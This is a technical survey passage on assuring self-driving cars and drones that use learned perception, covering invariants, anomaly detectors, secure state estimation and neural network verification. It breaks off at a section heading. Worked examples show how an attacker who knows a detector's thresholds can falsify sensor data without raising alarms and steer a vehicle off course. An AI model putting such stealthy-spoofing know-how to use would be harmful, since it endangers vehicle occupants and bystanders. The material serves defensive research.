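# Assuring drones and self-driving vehicles that rely on learned perception: security, formal methods and control theory

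## How a vehicle with learned perception works and what assuring it means

Self-driving cars and autonomous drones are cyber-physical systems, which are computers coupled to physical machines through sensors and actuators. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021). Machines were correcting themselves from measurements long before that. The steam governor, which dates from 1788, measures the speed of a shaft directly, but a self-driving car has to extract the distance to a stopped truck from a camera image. The component that does this is usually a neural network, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line. This learned perception sometimes gets the distance wrong, either on its own or because somebody interferes with it.

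Assuring such a vehicle means giving good reasons to believe that it will stay safe all the same. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe verification as the process of establishing "justified confidence" in safe and correct operation. A thousand uneventful test drives produce confidence, but whether that confidence is justified depends on what could go wrong on the next drive.

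### One cycle of the control loop

A car is approaching a truck that has broken down in its lane. A camera records an image, a LiDAR unit measures distances with laser pulses, and a radar does much the same with radio waves. Neural networks turn this data into a list of objects with positions and sizes. Other software combines the list with earlier ones and with measurements of the car's own motion, which smooths out single bad frames. The result is an estimate of the state, meaning the numbers that describe the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment. In this example, the car's speed and its distance to the truck are enough. A planner selects a manoeuvre based on the estimate, a controller converts the manoeuvre into a braking or steering command, and the actuators carry it out. The camera then records the next image from the car's new position.

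These steps run on different timescales. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems withstand trouble, describes planning on three timescales (the whole trip, the next few seconds, and fractions of a second) and control on a timescale of a few milliseconds. Drones need especially fast control loops to stay level. On PX4, a common flight controller, the innermost loop runs 400 times a second and the loop that follows the planned path runs 100 to 250 times a second, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones.

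*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) splits the control loop into three functions. Perception h turns sensor data into an estimate x̂ of the state. The controller g turns x̂ into a command u. The dynamics f are the equations that give the next true state from the current true state x, the command u and any disturbances. The difference between x̂ and x is the perception error. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because safety depends on x, since a car collides at its true position, while the controller has only x̂.

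Some driving systems replace the whole chain with a single network that maps images to driving actions. Such a system may never produce an explicit x̂, in which case there is no perception error to measure or bound, at least in this form. Zhang and colleagues leave these systems out of their survey.

### The stopping car

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². It takes 4 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it covers 40 m. In general, a car with speed v and deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Its safety margin is the gap to the truck minus this stopping distance.

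The braking figure is realistic and a little cautious. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires an automatic emergency brake to command a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s² once it detects an imminent collision, and the dry-road friction it assumes would allow nearly 9 m/s². On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the same car needs 50 m to stop.

The safe set consists of the states from which the vehicle can still avoid harm. For this car, it is every combination of gap and speed with a margin of zero or more. A car 30 m from the truck at 20 m/s has not yet collided, but it is outside the safe set because, if steering is ignored, no command can prevent the collision. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) makes the same distinction for a car that must stop before a critical position. The forbidden states are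 those where the car is past the position and still moving, and the inadmissible states are those from which the forbidden ones are unavoidable.

A set is invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. For the stopping car, the proof uses the rate at which the margin changes, which is −v(1 + a/b) when the car accelerates at a (negative when braking). At 20 m/s, coasting reduces the margin by 20 m per second, and accelerating at 2 m/s² reduces it by 28 m per second. Under full braking, a equals −b and the margin stays constant, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. So a car that brakes fully whenever its margin reaches zero stays in the safe set until it stops.

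Selvaraj and colleagues proved results of this kind for five variants of a decision module, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Their proofs hold for whole ranges of speeds, braking limits and sampling times, so one proof applies to many cars. Sampling time matters because the car keeps moving between decisions. At 20 m/s, a car whose controller acts every 0.1 seconds travels 2 m between decisions, so it has to start braking 2 m earlier.

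The invariant changes slightly when the vehicle in front is moving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances in traffic. Its invariant is that the farthest point where the rear car might stop is behind the nearest point where the front car might stop. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear one brakes at 5 m/s² and the front one might brake at 8 m/s², the rear car stops after 40 m and the front car after 25 m. The gap must therefore be at least 15 m, plus any allowance for reaction time.

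Reachability analysis addresses the same question by computing every state the system can reach under given inputs and disturbances. If the car is 45 m from the truck and can hold any constant acceleration between −5 and +2 m/s², one second later the gap is between 24 and 27.5 m and the speed is between 15 and 22 m/s. At +2 m/s², the car then needs 48.4 m to stop but has only 24 m. Only states near the full-braking end of the range are still in the safe set, and full braking keeps the 5 m margin intact. The method doesn't require anyone to devise an invariant, but the sets grow and become hard to compute when the state has many variables and the dynamics are more complex than in this example.

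### When a perception error matters

The arithmetic so far used the true gap. If perception overstates the gap by 10 m, the controller brakes when the reported gap is 40 m and the true gap is 30 m, and the car hits the truck at 10 m/s. If perception understates the gap by 10 m, the car stops 10 m early. An overstatement of 10 m at a distance of 200 m has no effect if it is gone by the time the car reaches its braking point. Errors in speed also matter, and braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 22 m/s whose software reports 20 m/s needs 8.4 m more to stop than the controller allows for.

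Average accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to safety, since it gives all these errors the same weight. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker's false sensor data does harm only if it survives the merging of sensor data and the later modules, and then changes how the vehicle moves. An object that an attacker erases from the LiDAR data may still show up in the camera images. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, may skip motion prediction for objects that are not moving fast enough, which would block one published attack that relies on a false forecast for a parked car. Later modules can also make an error worse, for example by turning a small position error that persists over several frames into a predicted collision.

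If someone can guarantee that perception never overstates the gap by more than 3 m, and the reported speed is correct, the controller can brake when the reported margin drops to 3 m and the invariance proof holds again. Justifying the 3 m bound is difficult, and how to do it depends on what causes the perception error.

### Faults, unfamiliar inputs and attackers

Suppose the camera delivers ten images a second and the network misses the truck in one image out of a hundred, at random. The probability of missing it for a full second, or ten images in a row, is then 1 in 10²⁰, which is small enough to ignore. Engineers can handle random faults like these with averaging, redundancy and probability theory. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models missed detections as random switching between two conditions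 and measurement noise as a continuous random process. It then proves stability (roughly, that the system settles instead of drifting off) for a class of vehicles and applies the result to adaptive cruise control.

Next suppose that the truck lies on its side and the training data contained almost no overturned trucks. If the network misses the truck in one image, it will probably miss it in the next, because the cause of the miss is still present. If one second of misses begins just as the margin reaches zero, the car starts braking 20 m from the truck and hits it at about 14 m/s, although no part has failed. Selvaraj and colleagues note that industry standards treat such hazards separately, with ISO 26262 covering hazards from malfunction and ISO/PAS 21448 covering those from unintended behaviour. Error rates from past data are weak evidence of how the network will perform here, because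 the inputs no longer resemble that data. More data would help, but Bagchi and colleagues expect it to contain few failures and almost no catastrophic ones.

An attacker can cause the same ten misses on purpose and time them for the second when the margin is zero, so how often this would happen by chance no longer matters. Cardenas argues that traditional protections, including fault detection and robust control, generally assume independent, non-malicious failures, and that exploiting a wrong assumption is the easiest way to get past a protection. He also describes stealthy attacks, in which each falsification is too small for the fault detector to flag, but the falsifications together move the system into a dangerous state over a long time.

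Bagchi and colleagues group attacks, environmental disruption and failures together as "perturbations". This makes sense for recovery, since the right response to all of them may be to pull over, but it is risky when assessing evidence. A bound that holds for every error up to 3 m also covers an attacker who can cause no more than 3 m of error, but we can infer very little about the effect of an attacker from an error rate measured without one.

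### What an attacker can know and touch

The attacker furthest from the vehicle can change only its surroundings, for instance with a patch on a road sign or an odd object beside the lane. An attacker with access to the sensor signal can send counterfeit satellite navigation signals or laser returns, or disturb a drone's gyroscope with sound. Neither kind of attack requires breaking into a computer. Access to the data link lets an attacker alter, delay or block measurements on their way to the controller. An attacker with access to the onboard software can send commands to the brakes directly, without fooling perception, so guarantees about perception are of little use and the defence has to come from ordinary computer security. Cardenas's own map is finer, with eight points of attack around the control loop, including the actuators and the tools that configure the controller.

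Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, classify attackers by what they know about the system beforehand, which data they can read, and which data they can change. In their scenarios, the attacker tries to push the system out of its safe set without setting off the anomaly detector, a program that raises an alarm when measurements disagree with those predicted from the system's dynamics. A replay attack, which feeds old sensor recordings back in, requires access to read and overwrite the data but no knowledge of the dynamics. A covert attack, which is undetectable in theory, requires full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector. The experiments used a laboratory rig of four water tanks, but the same classification carries over well to cars.

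Zhang and colleagues find that many studies of attacks on vehicles assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the victim's software, and that attacks without this knowledge are usually weaker. One attack uses the victim's own LiDAR image, which a remote attacker would be unlikely to have.

### Three disciplines and what they take for granted

Cyber-physical security researchers run experiments to find out what an attacker with a given kind of access can do to a vehicle. For defence, they use physics to check whether the vehicle's measurements fit its expected motion. They often assume that fooling one component endangers the whole vehicle. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines several sensors. The danger from the other 55 is therefore largely unmeasured, and could be higher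 or lower than the papers suggest.

Formal methods are mathematically rigorous ways to specify and verify systems. Their strength is that a proof about a model covers every behaviour of that model, including ones that no tester would think of. The proofs usually assume that the model and its inputs are correct. For example, the proofs by Selvaraj and colleagues cover a decision module that receives position and speed from a separate sensing module, but they don't cover whether those values are correct. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers. Of these, 130 used model checking, which searches through all the states of a model, and only 31 dealt with any machine-learning component.

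Control theory contributes models of how the vehicle moves and the idea of designing for the worst case. Robust control looks for a controller that stays safe under the worst conditions within given bounds, including gusts, sensor noise and worn parts. This usually requires knowing the bounds in advance. A data sheet could often supply them for older sensors, but no data sheet gives the largest error a neural network will make on an arbitrary street.

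*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains that a guarantee proved about a model applies to the real vehicle only if the assumptions linking the two hold, and that a test should be able to show each assumption false. The paper collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels assigned to these assumptions, and sensing and perception for 8.5%. The true share for perception is probably somewhat higher, since some papers bury such assumptions inside a larger model. Perception assumptions made up a smaller part of the support for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, which is the reverse of what one would want. Many of the safety guarantees also hold only from stated starting conditions, just as the stopping car's guarantee requires it to start with a margin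 of at least zero.

### The kinds of evidence

No single method both provides a proof and justifies the assumptions it relies on, so developers combine several in an assurance case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. For the stopping car and its 3 m allowance, each kind of evidence contributes roughly as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
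|---|---|
| Theorems | If the gap estimate is at most 3 m too long, or an attacker controls only some of the sensors, does the car still stop in time? |
| Computed proofs about neural networks | For every image in a stated set, does the estimate stay within 3 m of the truth? |
| Statistical bounds | On roads like those in the data, how often is the estimate more than 3 m too long? |
| Attack and defence experiments | Can someone with a given kind of access push the error past 3 m, does the car then brake too late, and does an alarm come early enough to help? |
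| Case reports from research vehicles | Do verified software and safety monitors work on a physical machine, with its delays and imperfect brakes? |
| The record of vehicles in use | How often do such vehicles crash in ordinary traffic, and what went wrong when they did? |

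## Theorems on detecting and withstanding false sensor data

A car travelling at 20 m/s gets 2 m closer to a stopped truck every tenth of a second. If its sensors report that the gap has grown by 5 m in that time, the data is wrong, whatever the cause. Physics-based anomaly detectors look for such contradictions between sensor data and the laws of motion. Control theorists have proved how much false data such a detector can miss, and under what conditions software can still work out the true state.

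### Residual tests

A detector of this kind repeats three steps. It predicts the next measurement from the current state estimate and a model of the dynamics, subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement, and raises an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is too large. If the estimated gap is 60 m and is closing at 20 m/s, the prediction for 0.1 seconds later is 58 m, and a reading of 58.3 m gives a residual of 0.3 m. A state estimator, usually a Kalman filter, then moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the measurement, and moves it less if the sensor is noisier.

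Noise keeps the residual from being exactly zero, so the designer must decide how large a residual should trigger an alarm. The chi-squared test computes z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and Σ is their covariance in normal operation. With one sensor, this is (r/σ)², the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of sensors, as *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) explains. The designer can therefore choose a false-alarm rate and look up the threshold. For one sensor and a rate of 5%, the threshold is 3.84. If σ is 0.5 m, the alarm goes off when the residual exceeds 0.98 m in either direction.

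The chi-squared test evaluates each measurement separately, so it tends to miss a small error that persists. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds the errors up. In the form given in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020), it keeps a running total C, adds z − b at every step, resets C to zero if it would go negative, and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold τ. The constant b must exceed the normal mean of z, because otherwise C would climb without any attack. If b = 1.5, τ = 5 and an attacker holds the residual at 0.8 m, then z is 2.56 and the chi-squared test raises no alarm, but C grows by 1.06 per reading and passes 5 at the fifth reading, half a second into the attack. CUSUM is harder to tune, however. According to *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), no exact formula links τ to the false-alarm rate, though designers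 can approximate the relationship as accurately as they like.

An attacker who knows the tests' settings can evade both. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) analyses "zero-alarm attacks", which always keep the test value below the threshold. *Filtering Approaches* also describes "hidden attacks", which set off alarms only as often as false alarms would occur without an attack.

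In the example, a residual of 0.61 m keeps z at 1.5, so C never rises. Suppose the estimator corrects its estimate by a fifth of each residual. The estimate then overstates the true gap by about 0.12 m more with every reading, or 1.2 m more per second. If this starts when the truck is 200 m away, the estimate falls to 40 m after about 8.5 seconds, when the true gap is about 30 m. The same 10 m overstatement led to a collision in the earlier example, and here it sets off no alarm. In general, the detector limits how fast the error can grow but not how large it can become. The example is idealised, and experiments are needed to find how early such detectors react on real vehicles.

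### Attacks that no monitor can detect

A better test might catch this attack. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked which attacks would escape every possible test. They modelled a linear system without noise and an attacker who knows the whole system and its state at all times. An attack is undetectable if the system could produce the same outputs with no attack, starting from some initial state. In symbols, y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t, where x₁ is the true initial state, u is the attack, and x₂ is the initial state in the case without an attack. Both cases produce the same measurements, so a program that relies only on those measurements must give the same answer for both.

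An attacker can carry out this kind of attack on a car with a single range sensor by adding 15 m to every reading from the moment the truck comes into range. A true gap of 45 m then appears as 60 m, and the readings are identical to those of an unattacked car 15 m further back. If the attacker starts halfway through the approach, the sudden 15 m jump is detectable.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also worked out what different kinds of monitor can detect. A static monitor only compares measurements from the same instant, so it would miss a gap that shrinks by 18 m per second while the speedometer shows 20 m/s. A dynamic monitor also uses the equations of motion and would detect the mismatch. An active monitor adds a secret test signal, such as a slight tap on the brakes, and checks whether the measurements respond. This exposes a replay attack, since old recordings don't contain the response.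 But the test signal doesn't help against the worst attacks. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that any attack that is undetectable without the signal is still undetectable with it. The added 15 m is one such attack, because the falsified gap responds to the brakes exactly as the true gap does.

In the second part of the same work, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) construct a residual filter that detects every detectable attack on such a system if it starts from the correct state. (Otherwise, it may miss an attack that fades as quickly as its own starting error.) So for linear systems without noise, no other detector can catch more attacks than this filter, and a vehicle that already has it can catch more only by adding measurements or protecting existing ones.

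### Recovering the state from partly false data

Suppose a camera, a LiDAR unit and a radar all measure the gap to the truck, and an attacker can falsify at most one of them. The camera reports 60 m, the LiDAR 45 m and the radar 46 m. If the true gap were 60 m, both the LiDAR and the radar would have to be false, but the attacker can falsify only one sensor. The camera is therefore the falsified sensor, and the gap is about 45 m.

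Without the radar, the remaining readings of 60 m and 45 m can't both be right, so the attack is detectable. But the data are equally consistent with a truck 45 m away and a falsified camera, or a truck 60 m away and a falsified LiDAR unit. Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack unidentifiable if a different set of attacked components, no larger than the real one, could have produced the same measurements. The car can still act safely by braking for the shorter gap. Control methods that stay safe in every plausible state use the same idea.

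The general condition is based on observability. A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state. The stopping car is observable with only a range sensor, because two successive readings give the closing speed as well as the gap, but not with only a speedometer, because the truck could be at any distance. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed. They proved that, without noise, software can recover the exact state when up to k sensors give false readings if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable. The false readings can take any values at any time, but the attacker must control the same set of sensors throughout.

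To see where the factor of 2 comes from, suppose two different states both explain the data, each with at most k false sensors. At most 2k sensors are then false under at least one explanation. The rest are intact under both, so their readings fit both states. If those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same, which contradicts the assumption.

Conversely, suppose two states would produce the same readings on all but 2k sensors. An attacker can then falsify k of those 2k sensors to match the wrong state. The other k match the true state, so the data fit both states equally well. With two range sensors and k = 1, this happens when one reads 60 m and the other 45 m.

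Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues explain the same result using error-correcting codes in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015). These codes let a receiver repair a message that arrives with some wrong symbols. Each sensor's series of readings corresponds to one symbol. Detecting k false symbols takes less redundancy than correcting them, so k-sparse observability is enough for detection. The numbers below are for sensors that each measure the gap without noise.

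| Range sensors | Most false sensors the car can always detect | Most false sensors it can always correct for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

No method can therefore guarantee recovery once half or more of the sensors are false, as Shoukry and Tabuada point out. The number of sensors can also overstate how many false ones a system can withstand. Ten extra speedometers would not help the car in the example, because they carry no information about the gap.

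Learned perception makes the counting even harder. Three cameras that feed copies of the same network count as three sensors, but all three are wrong at once if the network doesn't recognise an overturned truck. Under the theorem, each miss counts as a false reading, even without an attack. An object placed on the road can also fool the camera and the LiDAR unit together, which makes both readings false. The theorem is correct for a given k, but it doesn't provide a way to determine k for a real car.

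Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues extended the result to false commands in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019). They let an attacker falsify up to r actuators as well as s sensors, and proved that the state can be recovered if and only if, after any 2s sensors are removed, the remaining sensors still determine it even when any 2r actuators receive unknown commands. They also note that for linear systems, recovering the state and identifying the attack are equivalent problems, so a solution to one provides a solution to the other.

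Finding the intact sensors can take a lot of computing, because the number of possible subsets grows quickly with the number of sensors. With 15 sensors, 5 of them false, there are 3,003 candidate sets of 10. Mishra and colleagues used a logic solver to rule out many sets at a time, which was about ten times as fast as trying them all. A car with five range sensors, two of them false, has only ten sets to check, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

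### What noise changes

The LiDAR reading of 45 m and the radar reading of 46 m disagree, although both sensors are intact. If every intact sensor is accurate to within 1 m, the truck is 44 to 46 m away by the LiDAR reading and 45 to 47 m away by the radar reading, so the true gap is between 45 and 46 m. Recovery now gives a range instead of an exact value.

An attacker gains more from a modest falsification than from a large one. If the camera's false reading is 47 m rather than 60 m, it agrees with the radar on a gap of 46 to 47 m, and the software can't rule out that the LiDAR is the false sensor. But whatever false reading the attacker chooses, the error is at most 2 m. Any two of the three sensors include at least one intact sensor, so any gap on which two sensors agree is within 1 m of an intact reading, and that reading is within 1 m of the truth. A controller that allows for a 3 m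 overstatement can tolerate this error.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the guarantee has to be statistical. Mishra and colleagues run a separate Kalman filter on every set of sensors that might be the intact ones, and accept a set if its residuals are about as large as noise alone would make them. They prove that, over a long enough time window and with high probability, the average squared error is essentially no worse than it would be with the least informative set of p − k intact sensors, where p is the total number. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker can make k sensors useless, for example by setting their readings to zero. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them reporting false data, only the set of intact sensors passed the test, out of ten candidate sets.

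*Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the work, shows why this works when the state is a single number. With at least 2k + 1 sensors, every candidate set contains an intact sensor, and a badly wrong estimate would make that sensor's residuals too large. The reasoning is the same as in the example with the camera reading of 47 m.

The guarantee is hard to apply to a braking car, because "long enough" might mean longer than the few seconds the car has, and a small average error still allows one large error at the moment when the car should brake. A bound on the error at every moment would be more useful. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) proves one for a class of systems that combine linear dynamics with certain nonlinear terms. The estimator chooses among estimates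 from different groups of sensors. Its error never exceeds the larger of two terms that don't depend on the attack. One depends on the initial error and fades with time, and the other depends on the size of the disturbances and noise.

### When every sensor may be false

All of these guarantees need enough intact sensors. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*. Their attacker controls every sensor, and its only constraint is to keep the residual below the alarm threshold. The largest possible estimation error then has two parts. One comes from real disturbances, which the estimator cannot correct without true measurements. The other comes from the false residuals and is proportional to the alarm threshold.

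In the paper's worked example, a system with two state variables and disturbances of up to 0.5, the error bound is 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under attack. About 5 of the 19.37 comes from the disturbances alone. An attacker who only feeds the estimator its own predictions, which gives a residual of zero, therefore still raises the bound to about four times its normal value, and no alarm threshold, however strict, could bring it back to 1.22. The bound also seems fairly tight. For 90% of 1,000 randomly generated systems with an estimator designed to limit attacks, it was at most 7% above the true worst case.

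These bounds matter to any component that assumes a limit on error. Stafström and colleagues simulated a safety filter, which passes a proposed command if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. When the filter allowed for an error of 1.22, the attack made the state look safer than it was and the system left its safe set. The system stayed safe when the filter allowed for 19.37, but an allowance 16 times as large would make a car stop far short of every obstacle.

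Designers can reduce the difference between the two bounds by making the estimator rely less on its measurements or by lowering the alarm threshold. The first change makes the estimator harder to mislead but less accurate in normal operation. The second can cause false alarms, but in many of the simulated systems, Stafström and colleagues could set the threshold 25% below the level that rules them out and still get few.

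However, a finite bound exists only if the system is stable by itself, meaning that its state settles without feedback. Otherwise, an attacker can make the error as large as they like. The stopping car's gap fails this condition because nothing in the physics corrects a wrong gap estimate. This is why the error in the residual-test example kept growing at 1.2 m per second.

### Limits for vehicles that steer by camera

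The theorems so far cover sensors that report a few numbers, and most assume linear dynamics. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) extends the analysis to nonlinear vehicles with learned perception. In its model, ordinary sensors report part of the state plus noise. A camera produces an image z = G(x), where G is an unknown, possibly very complicated function from the state x to pixels. A neural network extracts information about the state from the image, with an error below some bound γ as long as the vehicle stays near the states in the training data. The controller can use the network's output or map images directly to commands, so the model also covers driving systems that never compute an explicit state estimate. An anomaly detector receives the network's output and the other measurements. Without an attack, the controller brings the vehicle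 back towards its target, such as the centre of a lane, at an exponential rate.

The attacker can replace the images and the other measurements, with no limit on how much they change. Most research on adversarial images assumes instead that the attacker alters an image slightly to make the network misinterpret it. Here the network may interpret the false image correctly, but the image shows the vehicle somewhere other than its true position. Making the network robust to small changes in its input would therefore not prevent the attack.

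#### Stealth against every detector

Khazraei and colleagues define stealth independently of any particular detector. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than in normal operation, so the best detector does no better than a random guess. It is ε-stealthy if no detector's probability of raising an alarm is more than ε higher during the attack. For example, if ε is 0.01, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm during the attack with a probability of at most 6%. The limit applies at every time after the attack begins, even if the detector uses the entire record of measurements. An older definition let evidence build up steadily, so a detector with a long enough record could eventually succeed.

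The mathematical tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Let P, with density p, be the distribution of the measurement record in normal operation, and let Q, with density q, be its distribution under attack. Then KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) dy. This is the average strength of the evidence for an attack when one is taking place, and it is zero exactly when the distributions are identical.

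Khazraei and colleagues proved that an attack is strictly stealthy if and only if the KL divergence between P and Q is zero, and ε-stealthy if the divergence is at most log(1/(1 − ε²)), which is about 0.01 for ε = 0.1. The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best possible test between two distributions. The advantage of that test equals the total variation distance between P and Q, which is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)). A small divergence therefore limits how well any detector can distinguish P from Q, whether it uses a chi-squared test, CUSUM, or a current or future learned method.

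#### Why instability and good control both help the attacker

The proof that such attacks exist uses the vehicle's true state and a fictitious state that the falsified images and measurements all depict. The controller acts on the fictitious state and keeps it close to the target, so the data look like ordinary driving. Meanwhile, the difference between the two states grows under the vehicle's own dynamics, so the true state moves away from the target.

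The more unstable the vehicle is without feedback, the faster a small difference grows and the less time the attacker needs to do harm. The proof also relies on the unattacked system staying within its usual range for the whole attack, which is more likely if the attack is short.

Less intuitively, a good controller helps the attacker stay hidden. When the attack begins, the fictitious state differs slightly from where the vehicle would normally be, and a detector could pick up this initial mismatch. A good controller removes it quickly, just as it would correct for a gust of wind. The bound on the KL divergence is proportional to the sum of the squared mismatches over time, so faster correction lowers the bound. A less stable closed loop would leave more evidence, but it would be a poor defence because it would also make the car worse at staying in its lane. The same applies to perception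 error, since a large γ weakens the attacker's guarantee of stealth but also makes normal driving worse.

If the vehicle's dynamics are linear, knowing them is enough for the attacker. For nonlinear dynamics, an accurate running estimate of the true state also helps. Without one, the attacker has to trade off how far they can push the vehicle against how well the attack stays hidden.

#### The lane-keeping simulation

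Khazraei and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car driving at 25 m/s that had to stay in its lane. A controller trained by reinforcement learning received camera images and a heading measurement. A second network estimated the car's position in the lane for two anomaly detectors, a chi-squared test and a CUSUM test, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Under attack, the car drifted to the left or right of the lane, depending on the direction of the falsification. Averaged over 1,000 runs, each detector raised alarms at the same rate after the attack began as before it.

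These misses occurred even though the detector's threshold was unrealistically sensitive. The simulation ran at 100 steps per second, so a 5% false-alarm rate means about five false alarms every second, far more than a usable car could tolerate. With a realistic, higher threshold, the detector would miss even more.

However, the simulation shows only that two common detectors failed, not that every detector would. With the simulation's noise levels and starting values, the paper's formula for linear dynamics gives an ε of about 0.9 at best, which hardly restricts an ideal detector. A smaller initial falsification lowers ε, but in this case it makes the attack very slow. In the linear model of the car, the false displacement grows by about 2.5 cm per second, so a shift of 1 m takes about 40 seconds. An initial falsification one tenth as large lowers ε to about 0.14, but the same shift then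 takes more than six minutes.

The paper's other simulation, by contrast, is of a pendulum balanced upright by a camera-based controller. A falling pendulum speeds up by itself, and with the parameters used there, making the initial deviation ten times smaller delays the fall by only about 0.6 seconds. The attack described by the theorem is therefore a much more serious threat to systems that fall over quickly than to a car drifting slowly across its lane, where a driver or another sensor has time to notice.

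#### What the attacker needs

The assumptions about the attacker are strong. The attacker fully knows the vehicle's dynamics and how its control system is built, but not the noise statistics or the inner workings of the perception network. The attacker must also alter the camera images and the other relevant measurements together, so that they all show the same fictitious state. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that physical spoofing, such as injecting false laser returns, could do this for images, and expect that an attacker would need to modify the camera software or control the link between camera and controller. Ordinary computer security can therefore help prevent the attack, and protecting even one informative sensor can be enough to stop the measurements from agreeing. The simulated car had only two kinds of measurement to falsify, whereas a real car may also have radar, wheel-speed sensors,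 satellite navigation and a map.

Khazraei and colleagues prove that suitable false images exist but do not show how to compute them in general. Their conditions are sufficient for a stealthy and harmful attack to exist but not necessary, so a vehicle that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. They suggest that a vehicle that is stable without feedback would be secure, but leave the formal analysis to others. The finite error bounds that Stafström and colleagues proved for stable linear systems provide part of that analysis.

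## Machine-checked proofs about neural perception

Khazraei and colleagues assumed that a perception network's error stays below a bound γ. Neural network verification can prove such a bound. It treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and computes limits on its output for every input in a given set, including untested ones. For the stopping car, the ideal result would be a proof that the network never overstates the gap by more than 3 m.

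### Bounding a three-neuron network by hand

Suppose a toy network takes two pixels of a recorded image as input. Let a and b be the changes in their brightness, each between −1 and 1 on some scale. Two neurons compute h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b), and a third adds them to give y = h₁ + h₂, the number of metres by which the network overstates the gap. This error is zero for the unchanged image, and we want to know how large it can get.

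The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). When z is negative, the neuron is off and outputs zero; otherwise it outputs z. Without ReLUs, the whole network would be one linear formula and its maximum would be easy to find.

The crudest method propagates intervals through the network. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but loose, because h₁ reaches 2 only when b = 1 and h₂ only when b = −1, so they cannot both be 2 at once.

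Linear bounds keep track of such dependencies. Between −2 and 2, the ReLU curve stays on or below the line z/2 + 1, which joins its endpoints. So h₁ ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (a − b)/2 + 1. Adding the two cancels b and gives y ≤ a + 2 ≤ 3, which just meets the 3 m allowance. Lower bounds work the same way, with a line below the curve. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, carries such lines through every layer to produce two linear functions of the input that bound the network's output from below and above over the whole input set.

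If the controller allowed for only 2.5 m, a bound of 3 m would be too loose, and the tool would split the problem into cases. If the first neuron is off, y = h₂, which is at most 2. If only the first is on, y = a + b, which is also at most 2. If both are on, y = 2a, which is again at most 2. So y never exceeds 2, and this bound is exact because y = 2 when a = 1 and b = 0.

If n neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Tools therefore split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the field's annual competition, also tunes the slopes of the lines, builds the case conditions into the bounds and processes many cases at once on a graphics card, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample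 (an input that breaks the property), or no answer if time runs out.

### No formula for a runway

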